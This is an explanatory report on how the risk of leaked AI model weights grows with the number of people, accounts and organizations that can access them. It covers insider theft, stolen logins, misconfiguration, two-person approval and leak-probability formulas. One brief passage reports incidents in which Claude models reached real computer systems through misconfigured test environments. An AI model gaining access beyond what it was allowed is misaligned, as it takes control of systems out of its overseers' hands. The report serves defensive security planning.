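# How the risk of leaked AI model weights grows with the number of people and organizations that have access

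## What model weights are, how they leak, and what it means for risk to scale

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers, which the program combines with the user's text to produce a reply. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output, and nearly all of the model's abilities are stored in them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement.

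Developers therefore guard the file, but they also have to let people work with it. A leak is any event that puts a usable copy in unauthorized hands. The chance of one could change in different ways as more people and organizations get access. Doubling their number might double the risk, or increase it by somewhat less or more. The number might also matter little compared with the habits of the least careful person or organization. No published study has measured this relationship for model weights, so this report relies on evidence from related fields.

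### Why nobody can call a copy back

Training an AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights can use them immediately, paying only to run the model. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts this with the theft of a training technique, which helps only someone who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

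The developer also loses control over how people use the model. *Security*, a 2025 talk by Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on defending AI data centers against states, points out that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do neither when the model runs on someone else's machines, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes in its report on openly available weights. NTIA suggests that a model's size affects how well legal takedown requests work, since large models more often need commercial data centers. Such requests might help against a business renting servers in a friendly country, but they would do little against an intelligence service with its own data center.

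RAND identifies one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It adds that once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies has no value.

A model's size gives some protection against leaks. RAND assumed that frontier models, the most capable of their day, reach terabytes of storage, though for GPT-4 it had only an outside estimate. A firmer and more recent figure comes from *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released deliberately. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters (effectively another word for weights), and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. At sixteen bits per weight, a common format in training, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

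A file of 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive. Copying it takes about three and a half hours over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, but almost five months at one megabit per second. Output limits, which cap how much data can leave a system in a given time, are meant to slow copying in this way. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and how much they hinder legitimate users. Nobody could memorize a file this large, though an engineer might remember the model's design.

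### Three routes out

RAND lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to armed break-in. Three routes matter most here because each creates more chances for a leak as the number of access holders grows. An access holder is any person, account or organization that can read, copy or move the weights, or can grant itself the power to do so.

Weights can leak through insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access. Thiergart's example is a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. Those were documents, not weights, but someone whose job gives them access to weights could misuse it in the same way. Outsiders can also recruit or plant insiders. The methods on RAND's list include bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", which means getting one's own agent hired.

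Credential compromise occurs when an outsider obtains a legitimate user's login, key or session. In early October 2026 an intruder used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, to get into a number of customer accounts. The intruder reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of those accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights and adds that the company said in its first notice that it had found no sign of unauthorized access to customers' models. The company took about a month to report otherwise, which is a reason to treat any early count of leaks as a minimum.

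Later that month the company suffered a second breach. Attackers got into an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks's development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Customers had trusted Fireworks with their files, but the attackers got in through one of its suppliers. Sharing weights with one organization can therefore expose them to attacks on its suppliers as well.

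Weights can also leak through misconfiguration, without an attack on any person. Suppose an engineer copies a model to an online folder for a test, sets the folder so that anyone with the address can open it, and forgets about it. The weights are now exposed, even though every guard on the main copy still works. RAND makes the general point that a less secure surplus copy undoes an otherwise comprehensive security system. Such copies were not rare, at least until recently. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops.

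Some of the other methods on RAND's list depend little on how many people have access. A previously unknown flaw in the server software is equally dangerous whether ten people or a thousand have logins. Cutting the access list therefore doesn't reduce this part of the risk, and the three routes add to it.

### Attackers and security levels

How much risk each holder adds depends on who is trying to get the weights and what defenses they face. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The sums below are upper limits for a single operation.

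| Attacker category | Rough resources | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most of their efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with much less money and skill but real access | SL3: can likely stop them |
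| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | SL4: can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | SL5: could plausibly stop most of them |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND says that SL2 does not account for them, and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. To reach SL3, an organization reduces the number of people with authorized access and requires the rest to work through software that lets them use the model without copying the file. These steps also help against stolen logins, because an outsider who logs in with an employee's password gets the same access as the employee.

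An organization at SL2 that goes from 50 access holders to 500 has added 450 people whom its defences were not designed to resist. At SL3 the same expansion should add less risk, though nobody has measured how much less. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI laboratories and government partners, keeps RAND's scale and sets out controls for that level.

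### Four shapes of growth

RAND's experts scored each attack by the odds that a single operation would succeed, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. The chance of a leak should similarly rise with the number of people and organizations that hold the weights. The closest claim comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write that the risk of theft or leakage rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with a given training technique. They are describing techniques rather than weights, however, and don't specify how fast the risk rises.

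Risk grows linearly with the number of holders if each new holder adds the same amount. It levels off if later holders add less than earlier ones, and grows faster than linearly if they add more, perhaps because managers know less about each person in a large group. Under weakest-link risk, the least secure holder sets the level of risk, so the number of holders hardly matters. A new holder raises the risk only if it is less secure than all the existing ones.

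The table illustrates these shapes with invented numbers. In the first two results columns, the per-holder rate is 0.1%, which is each holder's independent chance of causing a leak in a given year. In the third, the rate starts at 0.1% and doubles each time the group grows tenfold. The last column assumes that one attacker a year targets the weakest holder. The attacker has a 1% chance of success until a careless holder joins somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, which raises the chance to 20%.

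| Holders | Linear: expected leaks per year | Levelling off: chance of at least one leak | Faster than linear: expected leaks per year | Weakest-link: chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.2 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 4 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 80 | 20% |

The linear column and the levelling-off column describe the same people behaving in the same way. The expected number of leaks is an average over many imagined repetitions of the year and can rise without limit, while the probability of at least one leak cannot exceed 100%. Two people can therefore disagree about whether risk is linear only because they mean different quantities. While the probability stays under about 10%, the two measures are nearly equal and both grow roughly linearly.

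The column flattens because a leak is almost certain by then and the ten-thousandth holder can add little to the risk, so the flattening is not reassuring. A curve could look the same because a larger organization can afford better security, which lowers the leak rate per holder, but that would call for the opposite decision.

The risk of a leak grows with time just as it does with the number of holders. If the rates hold steady, a group of a hundred holders with a 9.5% chance of at least one leak in a year has a 39% chance over five years.

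Damage is a third quantity, and it need not follow either of the others. If the first leak puts the weights on the open internet, a second adds almost nothing, so the probability of any leak at all is the quantity that matters. If a foreign intelligence service steals a copy and keeps it to itself, a later theft by a criminal group would do separate harm, so the remaining copies are still worth guarding. Damage also depends on which model leaked. The loss of customers' unfinished models at Fireworks AI is little guide to the harm that would follow from losing a leading laboratory's best model.

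### Spreading the work or concentrating it

How the risk of a leak grows with access matters for deciding who should do frontier AI work and where. Proposals to spread the work over many laboratories, companies and government agencies would increase the number of organizations that hold the weights. If each runs its own copy, which RAND treats as a separate environment to protect, each also adds its own administrators, logins and suppliers. Proposals for a single site would mean fewer copies and fewer ways to reach them, but one failure there can expose everything.

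Suppose a government is choosing between three participating organizations and thirty. If risk grows linearly, the larger program carries about ten times the risk, and the government can weigh that against the value of the extra talent. If risk depends on the least secure organization, thirty well-run organizations may be nearly as safe as three, and the government should focus on setting admission standards and expelling the worst performer. If risk grows faster than linearly, admitting even thirty well-run organizations could be a mistake.

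Concentration also has drawbacks. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data center in the desert, and that the strict division of information typical of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Most uses of a model do not require the freedom to read the whole weight file, as RAND observes. An organization can therefore let many more people use a model than can access the file, which may avoid some of these problems. A thousand researchers who query the model through a well-built interface may add less risk than ten administrators who can copy the weights.

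## Who has access to model weights, and how to count them

The chance that an AI model's weights will leak depends on the number of effective access holders, meaning everyone whose betrayal, error or stolen login would be enough to expose the weights, whether or not the developer has listed them. A developer counting these people will probably start with its list of those authorized to handle the weights. That list may leave out an administrator who can add names to it, or a cloud company's technician who services a machine running a copy of the model. Effective holders are therefore much harder to count than the names on the list.

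More people may have access to model weights than readers of a company's security policy expect. Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not claim that its current protections would stop "sophisticated insiders", which its *Risk Report* (2026) defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. Habryka (2025), a critic of the company's security policy, estimated in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this group numbers 2,000 to 3,000 people if it includes staff at the cloud companies that run Claude. Habryka wrote that people who had read the policy expected 50 to 100.

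An Anthropic employee replied that most of the people who meet the definition work inside the company, and doubted that thousands at its partners had authorized access. Habryka answered that almost nobody at the partners would be authorized, and that the question was who could get to the machines. Both of Habryka's figures are rough guesses, but they differ by a factor of at least 20 only because they count different people.

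Regulators may eventually get better figures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access. Its examples are querying a model, fine-tuning it (training it further) and accessing its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Developers would send these counts to regulators confidentially, because details of a company's defenses against insiders could help a malicious insider. The counts would still miss some people who effectively have access to the weights. They cover only the developer's own employees and contractors, not the staff of cloud companies, and none of the example categories fits a person who can grant access to others.

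### Inside the developer

The most obvious holders are the researchers and engineers who copy and move the weights as part of their work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that collecting the data, training the model and refining it afterwards takes many teams, which results in "many people with access to the model weights". The company's first defense is "least privilege", which means giving people access only if they need it and only for as long as they do. A dedicated team monitors how people use their access and looks for chances to reduce it.

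Time limits on access reduce the number of people who have it on any given day, but increase the number who have it at some point. If a laboratory gives 40 people access at a time and each keeps it for four months, 120 people have access over the year. This turnover makes little difference to the risk from stolen logins, since an attacker can use a login only while it works, and 40 work at any time. It could matter more for insider theft, because someone who has decided to steal the weights may need only an afternoon.

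Extra copies of the weights also add holders. RAND notes that researchers may copy the weights to a separate server to use them. Everyone who can log in to that server may then become an effective holder, including people who don't know the file is there.

A larger group of researchers may have permission to run their own programs on the weights but not to copy them. However, a program that can read the weights can usually write them somewhere else. RAND points out that even a function that returns a single weight can be run repeatedly until it has returned them all. It adds that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, gives its users full access to the weights. Unless the developer restricts what these programs can send out, the researchers who run them can copy the file. Employees who only type questions into a chat window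 can't copy it, so they don't belong in the count.

Administrators may never use the weights, but they can often gain access to them. Those who run the login system can typically add an account to an authorized group, or reset an authorized user's password and log in as that person. Those who run storage can often read the disks and backups, and those who run the computing clusters control the machines that load the weights into memory. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen session but doesn't reduce the number of administrators.

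The engineers who maintain the code that guards the weights also have potential access. RAND treats any code or configuration file that affects the system's security as being as sensitive as direct access to the weights. An engineer who has never opened the weights file may be able to change the program that checks permissions, and a small change there could let in anyone with a company login. At a firm where many engineers work on shared code, this group could easily be larger than the official list of people with access.

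Outsiders also cannot tell who is responsible for keeping these groups small. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses published safety frameworks, company reports and laws to describe a typical leading developer, then looks for gaps in that description. The public documents describe access controls in some detail but do not identify who sets the access policy, though the paper acknowledges that each company may well have such a person. The paper also finds that in code review, the only later check in the public record, reviewers assess changes one at a time and not their combined effect. A reviewer could therefore approve fifty reasonable exceptions without noticing that the number of effective holders had doubled.

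### Organizations that host a copy

Developers that do not publish their models' weights still place copies with other organizations. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Habryka inferred from the regions where Claude was available that many of each company's data centers hold the weights. Habryka also argued that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude and extract the weights. Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applies the same protections in its partners' clouds as elsewhere, but could not discuss specific partnerships.

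The number of cloud employees who count as effective holders depends mostly on the hardware. Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. If such protections hold, a technician who replaces a failed disk is not an effective holder. Habryka thought that a machine is extremely hard to protect from someone with unlimited physical access to it, and that most of the measures needed were not yet standard practice. If that is right, hundreds or thousands of cloud employees could count as effective holders.

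The risk depends on willingness to attempt a theft as well as opportunity. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. The Anthropic employee thought executives were unlikely to approve one unless AI became far more capable.

The number of hosts is also growing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Each new host is another holder of the weights, and some may be less well defended than the existing ones.

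Anthropic provides government agencies with versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it did not monitor how these customers used the models. An account only lets a user query the model, so having one does not make the user an effective holder. The people who administer those clouds might be effective holders, but a developer outside the classified network would have difficulty checking.

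OpenAI has gone further and delivered a copy by hand. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), its representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed security officers and the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network with no outside connection. This isolation makes a stolen password much less useful to a distant attacker, but it doesn't prevent theft by the people who run the machine, whom the laboratory, not OpenAI, chooses. Any other customer that runs a closed model on its own premises also chooses the people who run its machines.

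### Suppliers, contractors and automated accounts

Software suppliers can effectively hold the weights without receiving a copy. Backup and monitoring programs often run with administrator rights, so someone who controls a supplier's updates may control the machines that hold the weights. The attackers who reached Fireworks AI's development machines through an outside cloud provider exploited a similar dependence. RAND's benchmark for SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights and requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

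Contractors who rate or label a model's answers can ordinarily use the model but have no access to its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts their number at roughly 50,000, vetted only by the vendors that employ them. Counted as access holders, they would far outnumber every other group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few such contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program query a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, but did not obtain any weights.

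Programs can also have access to the weights, through logins called service accounts. For example, the program that loads the weights each time a new server starts has to read the whole file. It usually has to do this at any hour with no one present, so its login can't depend on someone touching a security key or approving the request. Anyone who finds the account's password in a configuration file can read the weights too. RAND therefore expects security teams, from SL2 upwards, to track which devices, services and processes have access, as well as which individuals.

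AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, also count if they have permission to access the weights. They can also gain access that nobody intended them to have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on July 21, 2026, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office.

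A single total that includes people, accounts and agents mixes different things. An engineer with three logins is one person who might leak the weights deliberately, but gives a password thief three targets. For misconfiguration, the number of copies and the number of people who can change their settings may matter more than the number of people or logins overall. A careful developer would count people, logins and copies separately, and use the count that fits the kind of leak it is worried about.

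### How a second approver changes the count

Companies can also reduce the count without removing anyone from their job, by requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. RAND's SL3 calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy, and for at least two people to approve each change to sensitive code. Where such a rule works, the people it covers no longer count as effective holders, because one betrayal or one stolen login is not enough to expose the weights.

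Suppose a leak requires two people to fail, and each of forty people has an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 3.9%, while the chance that two or more fail is about 0.08%, roughly fifty times lower, even though forty people form 780 pairs. For betrayal, 0.08% is probably too high, since two would-be thieves would also have to find and trust each other.

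For stolen logins, that figure may be far too low. The same fake login page can steal two colleagues' logins in one morning, and the attacker can then submit a request from one account and approve it from the other. To defend against this, RAND's benchmark for SL4 requires changes to the code that controls access to the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices cannot put a change into effect overnight.

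A rule that requires a second person's approval protects only the step it covers. If someone must approve a researcher's request for access, but nobody has to approve what the researcher does next, the researcher can still copy the weights alone. RAND also warns about ways around the rule, such as a feature that lets an engineer force a change through without review. Anyone who can use such a feature, or switch the rule off, should still be counted among the people who can copy the weights alone.

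Approvers may also stop paying attention. Anthropic has seen this in a related setting, where employees review commands before an AI coding tool runs them. The review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and reviewers stop expecting trouble. The same could happen to someone who approves dozens of routine requests for weight access each week, and the second signature would then add little protection.

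### A worked example

The table describes a hypothetical laboratory with 40 people on its official list. All the numbers are invented, and each row leaves out anyone already counted above it. The last column shows how many holders could still expose the weights alone after the laboratory introduces two-person approval for copying the file, changing permissions and editing the code that guards the weights. Five administrators and five engineers keep emergency powers to bypass the rule, and the hosting partners have not adopted it.

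| Group | Power over the weights | Holders added | Running total | Can still act alone after two-person approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named holders | Copy | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Researchers who run their own code on the weights | Read, and so copy | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Administrators of logins, storage and clusters | Grant access or copy | 25 | 125 | 5 |
| Engineers who can change the guarding code | Grant access | 50 | 175 | 5 |
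| Suppliers' staff who control privileged software | Grant access or copy | 15 | 190 | 15 |
| Service accounts | Read | 30 | 220 | 30 |
| AI agents with their own permissions | Read | 20 | 240 | 20 |
| First hosting partner | Grant access or copy | 45 | 285 | 45 |
| Second hosting partner | Grant access or copy | 45 | 330 | 45 |

The laboratory has six times as many effective holders as names on its list, or more than eight times as many with two partners included. Two-person approval cuts the total by about a third, from 330 to 225. Those removed include all 40 named holders, assuming they have no other way to read the file. Most of the remaining people and accounts were never on the list.

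Further reductions would have to come from the other rows. If the laboratory moved the 60 researchers to an interface that cannot release the weights, the total would fall to 165. If both partners then adopted two-person approval and each kept five people with emergency powers, it would fall to 85, still about twice the number on the original list.

The partner rows are the least certain because they assume that the hardware keeps ordinary technicians away from the weights. If it didn't, and 500 people at each of the two partners could get to the machines, the partners would add 1,000 holders and outnumber everyone else. Also, not all holders are equally likely to cause a leak, so a laboratory with 330 holders does not necessarily face eight times the risk of one with 40.

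Even so, the example suggests that the number of names on the official list is a poor guide to how access grows. Before any partner joins, doubling the list from 40 names to 80 raises the number of effective holders from 240 to 280, or about 17%. Adding one hosting partner adds 45 effective holders, even if nobody there asks to see the weights.

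## Probability models with independent holders

Once a laboratory has counted its effective holders, it still has to turn the count into a chance of a leak. The simplest model treats every holder as an equally risky and independent source of leaks. Let p be the yearly per-holder rate. One holder then gets through the year without causing a leak with probability 1 − p. If nothing one holder does affects any other, these probabilities multiply, and all n holders get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

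1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n holders independently has probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately np − n²p²/2 when np is small. The first term, np, is the expected number of leaks, and the second corrects for years with more than one. The correction is only about 5% of np when np is 0.1, but it grows as np approaches 1, and beyond that the probability levels off toward 1.

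| Holders (n) | np, if p = 0.00001 | Chance of at least one leak | np, if p = 0.001 | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 | over 99.9% |

The risk grows almost linearly up to 10,000 holders at the lower rate, but at the higher rate its growth has already begun to slow at a few hundred. If p were 0.1%, the hypothetical laboratory would face an annual risk of 3.9% counting only the 40 names on its list, and 28% counting all 330 effective holders.

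A laboratory can also use the formula to limit the number of holders. To keep the annual risk below 5%, it could allow 51 holders at the higher rate and 5,129 at the lower one, so the choice of p matters at least as much as the formula. The Noisy Channel's *The Secret May Be to Keep Fewer Secrets* (2010), a blog post about technology companies, assumes that a company of 20,000 people has a 99% chance of leaking a given secret and derives from this a probability of slightly less than 1 in 4,000 that each person leaks it. At the same rate, a company of 900 has a chance of less than 20%, and one of 90 about 2%. The post gives no data to support the 99% figure.

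### Quist's formulas for government secrets

An attempt to supply actual rates came from the study of official secrecy. In the early 1990s Quist, in *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, proposed estimating how long a US government secret would last from the number of people who knew it. For deliberate disclosure to a hostile government, the formula is a straight line:

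probability = k1 × number of people who know

Quist estimated k1, the "disloyalty" constant, at about 1 in 100,000. This rough figure comes from publicly reported spy cases and is perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten. A secret known to 1,000 people would then have a 1% chance of deliberate disclosure, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. The formula is equivalent to np and works only when the result is small, since for 200,000 people it gives a probability of 200%.

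Quist did not say what period k1 covers. If 1 in 100,000 is an annual rate, the risk for a group of 1,000 people is 1% a year. If it is the share of cleared people who become spies at some point in a twenty-year career, the risk for the same group is about 0.05% a year. Quist also left out leaks to the press, and thought that counting every such leak in Washington might raise the constant to 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 1,000. A laboratory guarding model weights would have to count them, since a copy posted online is as much a leak as one sold to a spy agency.

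Quist modeled accidental disclosure by multiplying seven factors. The factors cover the steps from someone accidentally revealing a secret, in a letter or talk meant to be unclassified, to a foreign government receiving it.

| Factor | What it measures | Quist's rough values |
|---|---|---|
| kc | Carelessness: the chance that one communication contains a secret by mistake | 1 in 10,000 for writing to outsiders; 1 in 1,000 for speaking to them |
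| NP | Number of people who know the secret | Depends on the project |
| NCOM | Unclassified communications per person per year | Depends on the project |
| CREV | The chance that reviewers miss the mistake | 1 with no review; 1 in 100 with one review; 1 in 100,000 with two |
| COP | Copies of each communication | From one to several thousand |
| UAR | The chance that a copy reaches an unauthorized person | 1 if it goes directly to an outsider; 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for an internal document |
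| RTA | The chance that this person passes it to an adversary | 1 in 100,000 for a random recipient; 1 in 100 if foreign agents target the project's contacts |

Suppose 1,000 people each write ten letters a year to outsiders, one copy per letter. At Quist's rate of carelessness, one letter a year will contain a secret. If nobody reviews the letters and one recipient in 1,000 would pass the secret on, the annual risk is 0.1%. Risk in this formula is linear in the number of people, so doubling the staff doubles it. Adding one reviewer cuts it a hundredfold. The factors other than staff size vary so widely that two organizations of equal size could differ in risk by several orders of magnitude.

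The failure rate for two reviews also depends on independence. Quist assumed one reviewer who catches 99% of mistakes and another who catches 99.9%, and multiplied their failure rates to get 1 in 100,000. If both reviewers misread the same kind of ambiguous sentence, the true rate could be closer to 1 in 1,000, the better reviewer's failure rate.

These values don't carry over to model weights, because people don't accidentally disclose terabytes of data in a letter or over lunch, but the structure of the model might. The chance of accidental exposure would be the product of the number of people who can copy the weights, the number of copies each makes in a year, the chance of a wrong setting, the chance that checks miss it, and the chance that an outsider finds the copy. Quist's last factor isn't needed, because the leak has already happened once an unauthorized person has a usable copy.

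### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

The best-known estimate of p comes from a paper about conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how long a faked moon landing or a hidden cancer cure could stay secret if everyone at the relevant institutions knew. He modeled exposure as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that occur at random with a known average rate. If φ is that rate per year, called the hazard, the chance of at least one exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt). For N conspirators, Grimes set φ to 1 − (1 − p)^N.

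Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated annual rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment from Black men in Alabama | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
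| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The first headcount is the agency's entire staff. Grimes chose high headcounts because a larger group lowers the estimated leak rate per person, and then used the lowest of the three rates. Even so, under this model only about 2,500 people can know a secret if its chance of exposure over five years must stay below 5%.

Assuming a low leak rate is cautious when the aim is to show that a large conspiracy would fail. Using the same rate of 4 in a million to plan a laboratory's security would be incautious, because a rate that is too low makes a long access list look safer than it is.

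The paper also contained an error that its reviewers missed. To allow for conspirators who die or drop out, Grimes put a changing N into a formula that holds only for a constant rate. The resulting curves showed the total chance of exposure rising and then falling. Three days after publication, the reader comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the product φt with the hazard added up over time, as the comment required. The results for groups of constant size, including all the headline figures, did not change.

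The corrected version is better suited to weights because the number of holders rarely stays constant. If a laboratory has 50 holders for six months and 500 for the next six, its exposure over the year is 275 person-years, not 500. Quist had already suggested using person-years to decide when to review whether a secret was still worth keeping.

### The 63% ceiling

Even after the correction, Grimes's model wrongly uses the probability 1 − (1 − p)^N as a hazard rate. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the model caps the chance of exposure within a year at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, however many people know the secret. Under this model, a million people who were each almost certain to talk within the year would still have about a 37% chance of keeping the secret.

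For small p, the standard hazard is Np, which grows without limit as N increases. Over one year it gives almost exactly the same probability as the independent-holder formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N. (The 63% in the table at the start of this section has a different cause, because np happens to equal 1 in that row and exceeds 1 in the next.) Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch skeptics' site, identified the mistake in a footnote and noted that the two versions give nearly the same results for the three scandals but diverge for hundreds of thousands of people.

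Grimes's own figures show this error. For a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants, Np is 1.68 a year, but the paper's term gives 0.81. The hoax therefore takes 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, instead of the 1.8 years given by the standard hazard. The size of the error also depends on the time unit. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, kept the same term but worked in weeks, and a conspiracy of 886,640 drug company employees reached a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. Calculating in years, with the same people and underlying rate, would give about 160 weeks.

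For a laboratory with a per-holder rate of 0.1%, the flawed version gives an annual risk of 9.1% with 100 holders, 47% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The standard version gives 9.5%, 63% and over 99.9%. In the flawed version, risk levels off well short of certainty, but this is an artifact of the algebra.

### Can anyone estimate p from scandals?

Even with the formula corrected, the estimate of p is unreliable because it rests on three scandals that were all exposed, and such a sample leaves out secrets that were never exposed. If, for every program like PRISM, nine others of the same size had stayed secret for the same six years, one exposure would be spread over ten times as many person-years, and the estimated rate would fall by a factor of about ten. Grimes conceded that this could bias the rate upwards but thought that the inflated headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right,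 but the two errors have opposite effects and nobody knows the size of either, so the result is not a reliable lower limit.

The headcounts could be very wrong. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the PRISM figure includes everyone at the agency, even janitors, though only hundreds or even tens of people might have known. With 300 people instead of 30,000, the same calculation gives a rate a hundred times higher. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Robbins also objected that three cases whose rates differ more than fiftyfold could not give a general value. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

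The estimated time to exposure depends heavily on the assumed leak rate. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculated that a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure at Grimes's preferred rate. At the rate from the FBI case, it would take roughly 124 years.

Another objection, which Hagen (2022) discusses in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance programs and disagreed with them. Hagen adds that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, so the relevant group is everyone in a position to find out. The size of that group is hard to measure and has little to do with total staff. A laboratory has the same difficulty counting effective holders, and a rate calculated from one kind of headcount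 gives a meaningless result when multiplied by another.

More broadly, Ross disputes what the paper calls the "argument from loose lips", the claim that big conspiracy theories must be false because so many people could not keep quiet. Part of the critique concerns independence, since someone who has kept a secret for ten years is probably more likely than a newcomer to keep it for an eleventh, and conspirators can threaten one another into silence. Ross also denies that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, because people may not believe a drunken confession in a bar. That last point has little force for model weights, since a stolen file works whether or not anyone believes the thief.

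Grimes's rate also leaves out exposure by outsiders. This omission is serious for model weights because a laboratory's p has to include the chance that an attacker steals a holder's login, and the three scandals provide no information about that chance.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Even with a sound estimate of the average leak rate, individual holders' rates would differ. The chance that nobody causes a leak is then the product of each holder's chance of not causing one. When the sum of the rates is small, the overall risk is close to that sum, so the average rate still predicts it well. For example, 990 careful holders with a rate of 0.001% and ten careless ones with a rate of 1% have a combined risk of 10.5%, compared with 10.4% for 1,000 holders who all have the average rate.

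The ten careless holders account for about nine-tenths of the risk, which the average does not show. Removing them would bring the annual figure down to 1%, while removing ten of the others would barely change it. A laboratory that can tell the two groups apart can therefore reduce the risk much more by focusing on the careless holders than by cutting numbers generally.

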